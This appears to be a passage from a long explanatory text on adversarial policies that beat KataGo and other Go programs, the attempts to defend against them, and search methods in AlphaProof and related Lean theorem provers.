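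This would be a technicality against a person, but Wang and colleagues had set KataGo to play by these rules and switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. The rules were also among the most common in KataGo's training. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game even to a program that played random legal moves and passed when that would win.

A little search by KataGo almost eliminates the problem. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits per move. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16 visits. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

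### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, and it learned a different strategy. They call it the cyclic attack because it captures a group that forms a ring.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo played Black and made 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. (In Go, each stone played counts as a move, so a move is one ply.) At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary played mostly near the edges, which left KataGo in control of the centre.

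KataGo's stones surrounded the adversary's small square group. From move 74, the adversary surrounded those stones in turn, taking more than 100 moves to cut them off from the rest of the board. By then, KataGo's stones formed a ring around the square group, with the adversary's other stones outside it.

Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to the analysis, the saving moves were so simple that someone who had played for a few months might find them. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary's next move made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

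### Results against KataGo and other programs

The table gives the results of this second adversary, which made 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
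| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

KataGo played these games without the passing patch, so the adversary wasn't merely exploiting a side effect of the patch. Against the patched version with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of games.

Fifty games leave a wide margin of error. The true win rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91% at one million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so the drop between the two may be chance, but the decline from 97.3% is clear. At ten million visits KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. Ten million visits is still far more search than anyone normally uses, and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

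The attack wins or loses by large margins. In eight sample games against KataGo with ten million visits, shown on the project's web page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Training this adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because each game against a victim with a large search required so much computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. Finding the weakness for the first time therefore took a lot of computation. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since it became public in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

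Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, lost to the adversary much less often. But it had never trained against them, and its search used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Even a 3.5% win rate is remarkable, because the best humans almost never beat these programs.

### Losing to a beginner, and teaching an expert

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team also let the public play it on the Go server KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. In all these games the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have made it lose some games.

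Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts his strength at about that of an international master in chess, well below a top professional. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo that another user ran. He then won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat any opponent virtually every time.

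The attack transfers much better to other programs when a human plays it. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it was searching with 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person can adapt the general plan when the opponent plays something unexpected, while a trained network depends on details of KataGo's replies. Human success also shows that the weakness is general and that people can describe it in terms of groups and liberties, so it is not just a peculiar pattern of stones that confuses one network.

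### Why searching more doesn't fix it

In most games it loses this way, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. By then it usually can't save the ring.

A larger search would correct this if it reached positions where the ring was gone. But the search evaluates most new positions with the same network, which tends to rate the ring as safe as long as it is on the board. Averaging thousands of these evaluations still gives a high estimated chance of winning. Wu noted in 2019 that when every move looks about equally good, PUCT divides the visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. In these positions, the policy is unlikely to favour moves that save the ring or, on the opponent's turns, attack it.

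Suppose the capture takes six more moves and the policy gives each of them a probability of 10%. About one visit in a million will follow the whole line, or one in 100 million if the capture takes eight moves. The real probabilities vary from move to move, but in this example two extra moves cancel out a hundredfold increase in search.

The adversary learned to set longer traps. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. This averaged 6.4 moves in games that an earlier adversary won against KataGo with little search, and 8.4 in games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits. This is a version of the horizon effect that Berliner described, except that here the opponent has learned to place the loss beyond the depth of the search.

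More search helps with the shorter traps. Pelrine picked ten decisive positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to the earlier adversary. KataGo chose a winning move in 2 of them with 5,000 visits, 5 with 50,000, 7 with 250,000 and 8 with 500,000. The final adversary's traps were much harder. The researchers took five positions from games it had won against KataGo using a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits for each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

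The adversary also makes mistakes. In all ten of the lost games that the team examined, it had built a ring or something very close to one. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the ring. Sometimes this was because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help, and may have made it slightly worse.

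KataGo also gets simple problems other than rings wrong. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black wins by connecting a row of separate groups. Whenever White plays between two of them, Black only has to connect those two immediately. A person can easily follow this rule, but when KataGo played the position against itself, Black lost 40% of the games. Unlike the ring, this position is very unlikely to arise in a real game.

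### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the point in the network where the misjudgement appears. They made pairs of almost identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. In one pair from a real game, the positions differed only in the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not change the best move or which groups were alive, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

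Each of the main layers they compared has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. The two positions produced similar numbers in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a ring from another game and in one the researchers built by hand. They did not stand out when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken.

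KataGo's developers had by then started training it on ring positions, and a network from after this change differed from the older one in the same channels. The channels are therefore probably connected with the mistake, but they may not be its source, because the two networks had already begun to diverge clearly by about layer 21. Wang and colleagues also didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's moves improved, the kind of intervention that Jenner and colleagues used to test for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero.

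### Why self-play left the hole

Large rings whose survival is in doubt are very rare. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Wu guessed that they occur in less than 0.1% of games, and said that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years. Training reduces the network's average error, so a rule that works in more than 99.9% of games leaves little error to correct.

One such rule concerns false eyes, which look like eyes but don't protect a group. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explained that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail when the group loops back on itself, because two apparently false eyes can then keep it alive. He added that people sometimes make this mistake too, but they usually understand the exception once somebody explains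 it, while a network seems to need many examples. He also suspects that KataGo counts some of a looped group's liberties more than once.

Self-play makes such errors hard to discover because both players share them. If the network rates a ring as safe, the player who owns it won't defend it, and the other player has little reason to attack it. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the evaluation. Self-play does find weaknesses that its own moves are likely to expose, which is presumably why attacking KataGo took so much computation.

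Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's training only approximates them, with a limited network and number of games, so the proof doesn't apply. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues gave another reason to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. They argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. This may still hold among players who are all trying to play good Go, but the adversary's wins show that it doesn't hold for every opponent.

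An adversary that beat KataGo's strongest network did much worse against one of its weakest, a network from early in KataGo's training. Partway through the adversary's own training, its win rate against this early network fell while its results against later ones improved. The team's analysis suggests that the early network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save its stones, even though it understood the traps no better than the later networks did. The stronger networks had learned not to defend groups that looked safe.

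Programmers had already fixed some other weaknesses by hand. Go programs often misread ladders, long chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move, so Wu gave KataGo a separate routine that calculates how they end. Such a fix is possible only after someone has found the weakness. For rings, the developers added examples to the training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new forms of the cyclic attack also beat the retrained networks.

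### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The LessWrong post argued that Go programs were no longer superhuman, since strong human players could beat the best ones. One commenter objected that the credit belonged to the adversary, which had needed a lot of computation to find the attack. The post's author compared this to a chess player who uses a computer to prepare for a game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. If the computer finds a winning line and the player learns it and plays it, the player still wins.

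The commenter replied that someone who could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times might find weaknesses in him too, and that it would then be unclear who had beaten him. The post's author expected that only another top player could exploit any weakness in Carlsen. The disagreement depends largely on this expectation, which nobody can test on a human champion. Human players clearly have one advantage, though, because a person who lost a large ring in one game would be on guard in the next, while KataGo's network doesn't change between games.

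The same commenter also objected that the weakness might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew this after the researchers described their results against other programs. Wu wrote that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudge rings.

Elo ratings give each player a single number, so they can't represent a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and those humans beat the adversary. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which by the Elo formula would rate it about 620 points higher, above 5,100 and far beyond any human, but it ranks with novices on KGS. The estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at 128 visits assumes that no such circles exist.

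The researchers' own wording changed too. The 2022 workshop version of their paper was titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, and they adopted "superhuman" after beating KataGo when it used much more search. In 2024 Adam Gleave, one of the lead researchers, told a reporter that they had started saying "typically superhuman", according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

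Wu's description fits the evidence best, as long as the average is over people playing ordinary Go. KataGo beats the strongest professionals when they play that way, but its 2022 version would lose most of its games against experts who know the cyclic attack.

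## Attempts to defend Go programs

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original cyclic attack, tested three defences. None held against an adversary trained specifically to beat the defended program. A weakness like this ought to be easy to repair in Go, because the opponent can only play legal moves, KataGo is far stronger than people in ordinary games, and a novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

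### Three standards of robustness

The first standard is human robustness, which means never losing through a blunder that an ordinary player would have avoided. Tseng and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who can have a person of ordinary skill play some of the program's moves. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better with those moves. The observer chooses the moves because the person would otherwise have to guess when the program was about to go wrong. "Deliberately" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner capturing stones that are already dead.

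Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. For a 50% win rate, this can't exceed the computation used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half its games. Experiments can only set upper limits, since an undiscovered attack may need less computation.

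Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this rate with how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers made the first attempt in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. They raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variants. KataGo learned to defend well against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023 using 4,096 visits per move.

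Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received over twice as much of this training. One adversary exploited a weakness that does not involve rings. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo made 512 visits per move, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. But recapturing would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Even without the rule, the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo.

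Another adversary used a ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the ring and gift attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate fell to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games.

Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary that Wang's team had trained against the May 2023 network. The extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics card, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move.

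### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A natural defense is to keep finding attacks and training against them until none are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this with their own copy of KataGo, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength.

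With 256 visits per move, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But after nine rounds, the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits per move.

All nine adversaries captured rings. They varied the ring's size and position, and especially the group inside it, which was very large in one round and almost as small as possible in another. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all by capturing the inside group before the adversary captured the ring. KataGo's defence against one variant didn't reliably work against the next.

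As a further check, Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries that had played no part in the nine rounds. One gets KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays one point in the gap, the defender can play the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which uses up the ring's remaining liberties, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing any of several stones the adversary had left exposed. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network.

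The nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network that Tseng and colleagues started from won 66% of its games against the final defended version when both made 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo.

### A network without convolutions

All the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, although this is only probable for two closed-source ones. These networks focus on neighbouring points, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches. They trained it from scratch on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have learned the mistake from games played by convolutional programs.

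The transformer won two of three games against professionals. The project's web page *Vision transformer* describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The adversary's extra training for this attack took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer itself. KataGo's 2022 network had used more than 21,000, so a transformer with that much training might have been harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might not have the weakness.

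Some evidence suggests that architecture matters. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the average success rate of the cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test used an existing attack, and training on ring positions had also worked well until someone trained a new adversary.

### What the defences achieved

Stopping a known attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully defended program, if someone finds a way to generate the attacks with less compute.

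New attacks also became harder to find, at least against a program that searches a lot. The original adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days and won 97% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final adversary of the nine rounds had trained for 7,337 GPU-days, counting all the earlier rounds, and won 59% of its games against the defended version.

The table shows how some of the new attacks fared when KataGo searched more.

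| Defended network | Attack | Adversary's win rate with less search | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |
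| After nine rounds | Ring, after passing on the first few turns | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 |

The last two attacks almost stop working when KataGo searches eight times as much, and the gift attack also weakens. The others weaken much more slowly. KataGo needs more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

An adversary whose progress stalls may still find a stronger attack if it trains longer. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against large searches. The bamboo-joint adversary's progress had stalled when its training ended, and nobody can tell whether it would have made a similar jump. The nine rounds didn't slow this adversary down at low search. It won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the undefended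 network.

The defences did not come close to making the programs as robust as human players. An amateur can almost always respond correctly to these attacks, and a human expert successfully used several of them against the defended programs.

### Explaining the blind spot

The transformer experiment largely rules out convolution as the cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the research, had suspected convolution but conceded the point, then suggested that the attacks push the collapse so many moves ahead that the network doesn't detect the danger, so the search neglects the lines leading to it.

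This is a good account of why more search helps so little against rings, but it doesn't fit the gift attack. Wu replied that the gift attack involves no horizon effect, because the network misjudges something only two or three moves away. That would also explain why a modest search fixes it more easily. Even for rings, a distant collapse doesn't explain why the network errs in these positions and not in similar ones. Wu pointed out in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo solves similar life-and-death problems when there is no large ring but consistently fails when there is one.

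The transformer experiment doesn't rule out Wu's explanation, which is that the programs judge life by a local rule that fails when a group loops back on itself. He had linked this explanation to convolution, but a transformer could learn the same rule. Although a transformer can relate distant points, training does little to favor a more complicated rule if a local one gives the right answer in nearly all the training games.

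The gift attack seems to exploit a similar shortcut. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule changes. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape the adversary builds is fairly common in real games, where it is usually harmless. The network has apparently learned that the shape is safe, but not the rare exception.

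Such shortcuts most likely survive because self-play produces so few games in which they fail. Tseng and colleagues favour this explanation but say the fault could lie in deep learning more generally. Wu adds that ring positions vary enormously. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, the group inside may be alive or dead, and either side may have extra liberties elsewhere. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play explores them thoroughly.

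The explanation that best fits all three experiments is that self-play leaves some kinds of position almost unexplored, and the network generalises poorly from the examples it does see. A shortage of examples can't be the full explanation, because the nine rounds supplied plenty of rings and KataGo still failed on new variants. Separating the two causes would require training a strong Go program without ordinary self-play and then attacking it.

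### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since also moved to transformers. In September 2026 the project reported that training with the new networks was fast and healthy, but that they were probably not yet as strong as they should be. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the new design won't remove the ring weakness by itself. No published study appears to have trained a new adversary against these networks, so how well they would resist one is unknown.

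In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than the best humans, though perhaps by less than many people had assumed. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the head start was worth 18.5 points at the beginning of the deciding game and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. He avoided fighting, built territory and won the game by 11.5 points.

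Other professionals had lost overwhelmingly to KataGo with the same head start. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier version after giving it nine stones. Shin's win is therefore strong evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength but very little evidence about how well it would resist an adversary.

### Methods that aim for equilibrium

Some game programs use methods that aim to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might discover attacks like the ring and train the program to resist them. One candidate is DeepNash, DeepMind's program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than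 Go's. Another, PSRO, trains a population of strategies against one another. This is a more direct attempt to produce the variety that helped the team of AlphaZero players in chess.

Most of these methods come from games with hidden information, where a predictable player is easy to exploit. If a poker player bluffs only with certain hands, opponents soon learn which ones, so good play has to be partly random. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaZero-style search can't minimise exploitability in such games, and that the methods designed to do so typically don't scale to games with very complicated choices of action.

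Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, shows how far these methods have come. Players in this variant see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe how Obscuro chooses a move:

1. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them.
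2. It builds a small game from the sampled positions and the tree left over from its previous move.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium of that small game.
4. It uses the result to decide where to extend the tree, evaluates the new positions with Stockfish 14, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.
5. It plays a move from the resulting strategy, sometimes choosing at random among up to three.

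Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and beat the top-ranked player 16–4. That player had a night to study the first ten games. Still, 20 games against one person is a weak test for hidden flaws, given that KataGo's ring weakness went unnoticed for years.

Obscuro's method is not guaranteed to lower exploitability. With unlimited search, its tree-growing method would reach an equilibrium of the game it is searching. But to keep that game small, Obscuro drops positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm say this shortcut can make play worse, though they expect it to work well in practice. Obscuro limits its random choice to three moves and scored 70.2% against a version without this limit, but a match score doesn't measure whether the limit made it easier to exploit.

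Researchers have shown low exploitability directly for some smaller games. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and calculated that even a perfect opponent would win almost nothing against it. Stratego and Fog of War chess are too large for that calculation. Low exploitability is therefore only an expectation for DeepNash and Obscuro, based on how their methods work and on their results against ordinary opponents.

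In Go, an equilibrium method with a real network and limited training would fall short of its theoretical guarantee, as KataGo's self-play does, though it might explore more varied positions. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of the resulting program, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, would be a much harder test than more games against strong players.

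## AlphaProof and the search for formal proofs

KataGo can rate a doomed ring of stones as safe until just before it loses them, because nothing checks its estimates along the way. In formal mathematics, however, software can verify every step of a proof, so a program can search with unreliable estimates without accepting a false proof. DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method to formal proofs with AlphaProof, which in 2024 solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students.

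### Goals and tactics

A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a formal proof. Most of the programs described here use Lean, which comes with Mathlib, a large library of theorems that people have proved in it. A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check.

A user usually builds a Lean proof by giving commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a small example, the theorem that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k, for natural numbers n, m and k.

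1. An induction tactic replaces the theorem with two goals. One is the case k = 0. The other is to show that if the claim holds for k, it holds for k + 1.
2. The first goal, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, is just the assumption that n ≤ m, so one tactic finishes it.
3. For the second goal, a tactic applies a library theorem to remove the "+ 1" from both sides. This leaves n + k ≤ m + k, which the induction step already assumes.
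4. A last tactic points to that assumption. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

The parts of a game have close counterparts here.

| Chess | Formal proof |
|---|---|
| Position | Proof state |
| Legal move | Tactic that Lean accepts |
| Starting position | Theorem to prove |
| Win | No goals left |

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, but the number of possible proof tactics is unlimited, so a language model has to write candidates as text. A weak chess move may not lose the game, but a bad tactic can replace a provable goal with an unprovable one. Lample and colleagues point out that a program can waste much of its search on unprovable goals.

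GPT-f, an early program that Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced in 2020, used best-first search. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) explains that it expands the unexplored state for which the steps leading to it have the highest combined probability under the language model. It would therefore expand a state reached by one step with a probability of 0.2 before a state reached by three steps with a probability of 0.5 each, because the three steps have a combined probability of only 0.125. This ranking includes no estimate of how much work remains.

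### Combining the values of several goals

HyperTree Proof Search, which Lample and colleagues developed at Meta, added a value network, inspired by AlphaZero, that estimates the probability that the program can prove a goal. A tactic that creates several goals succeeds only if the program proves all of them, so the search multiplies their estimated probabilities.

Suppose tactic A leaves three goals. The program has proved one, so that goal has a value of 1, and it values the others at 0.8 and 0.5. Tactic A is worth 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Tactic B leaves one goal with a value of 0.6, so B is the better choice. Averaging the values of A's three goals would give about 0.77 and wrongly favour A.

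The product is right only if the goals are independent, which Lample and colleagues assumed for simplicity. If two goals with values of 0.5 both depend on the same missing idea, the true chance of proving both may be close to 0.5, well above the product of 0.25.

With 64 attempts per problem, the program proved 41% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school competition problems, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f. Lample and colleagues also tried choosing training examples much as AlphaZero does, by using every state the search visited often. In Metamath, a simpler proof assistant, the resulting program proved 51.6% of a set of validation theorems. It proved 68.6% when it learned only from the shortest proof it had found for each theorem. Those proofs contain only tactics known to work, so they leave out any that the search visited often but that led nowhere.

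AlphaProof values a state by the number of steps left, and when a state has several goals, it counts only the longest branch (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Suppose tactic A leaves two goals that need 3 and 8 more steps, and tactic B leaves one that needs 10. Counting the tactic itself as a step, A takes 1 + 8 = 9 and B takes 1 + 10 = 11, so AlphaProof prefers A. If it added up the steps for every goal, A would take 12 and B would still take 11, so it would prefer B. Hubert and colleagues say that their rule encourages the program to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The rule also ignores the work on every branch but the longest, so ten goals that need 8 steps each count the same as one.

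The search converts a length of n steps into a score between 0 and 1:

Q = γ^(n − 1)

where γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, A would score 0.9⁸ = 0.43 and B would score 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. These scores take the place of the average value in AlphaZero's PUCT rule.

Once the program has chosen A, it uses 1 − Q to decide which of the two goals to work on first. The 3-step goal scores 0.19 and the 8-step goal scores 0.52, so the program starts with the harder 8-step goal. If it can't prove that goal, proving the easier one achieves nothing. Finding a proof is therefore a minimax problem, as Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) explains. The prover picks the best tactic, and the hardest remaining goal corresponds to the opponent's best reply.

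### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters. It takes a proof state as input, generates several tactics and estimates the number of steps left. Lean tries each tactic, and the program discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.

In AlphaZero, a good move with a low prior can wait thousands of visits for its first try. AlphaProof has a worse version of this problem, because the right tactic may not be in the tree at all. It therefore generates more tactics at a state whenever

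n(s) ≤ C·N(s)^α

where n(s) is how often it has already generated tactics there, N(s) is the number of visits, and C and α are constants. If C were 1 and α were 0.5, a state with 100 visits would have received about 10 batches of tactics. The program thus widens its choice mainly where it is already searching most.

AlphaZero has to play a move, wait for a reply and search again. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to an early choice at any time. It stops when it finds a proof or uses up its search budget.

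### Eighty million problems

A chess program can generate an endless supply of positions by playing itself from one starting position, but a theorem prover needs a separate starting point for each problem, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced multiple versions of each problem, for a total of some 80 million Lean statements.

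Many translations were wrong. Experts judged that the system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems on the first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. A wrong translation is still useful for training, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

The network first learned from general code and mathematics, then from 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib. In the main training stage, AlphaProof attempted the translated problems and learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. The training system favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed more search on problems it had repeatedly failed to solve. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, more than 40 times as many as AlphaZero's chess training, and used newer chips. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

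As with the board games, training reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with only 300 visits per problem, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search.

### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof continues training while it works on the hardest problems. A language model writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, then writes variants of the promising ones. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements. A copy of the network trains on them and on the target until it proves the target or runs out of time.

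The table shows each method's results on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition.

| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
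| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 percentage points on each set. Training on variants added about 15 more, but used up to a thousand times as much compute as the longer search. With the most compute, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof (for example, "find all functions such that..."). Gemini proposed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof spent up to 10 minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

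AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, and two mathematicians who judged the proofs by the official rules gave them full marks. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, while a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, which would have earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold.

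Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems. The result shows that the method could find very hard proofs, but not that it matched the medallists under contest conditions.

### Writing whole proofs

A program can also write a complete proof, submit it to Lean and try again if Lean rejects it. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a language model to do this, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for any other. For the first training examples, a general model outlined each proof and a smaller model filled in the details. The final model solved 82.4% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192.

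ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system that also revises its failed drafts. The model writes intermediate results, called lemmas, and then uses them in the main proof. Lean checks each lemma separately, so the model can keep those that pass and revise the rest. With revisions, Seed-Prover solved one 2022 IMO problem on a budget equivalent to 64 to 256 proof attempts, compared with 8,192 without them. For the hardest problems, it starts with about 5,000 conjectures, tries to prove or disprove each one, and spends days building a store of lemmas. It then picks the few hundred most promising lemmas for the final proof.

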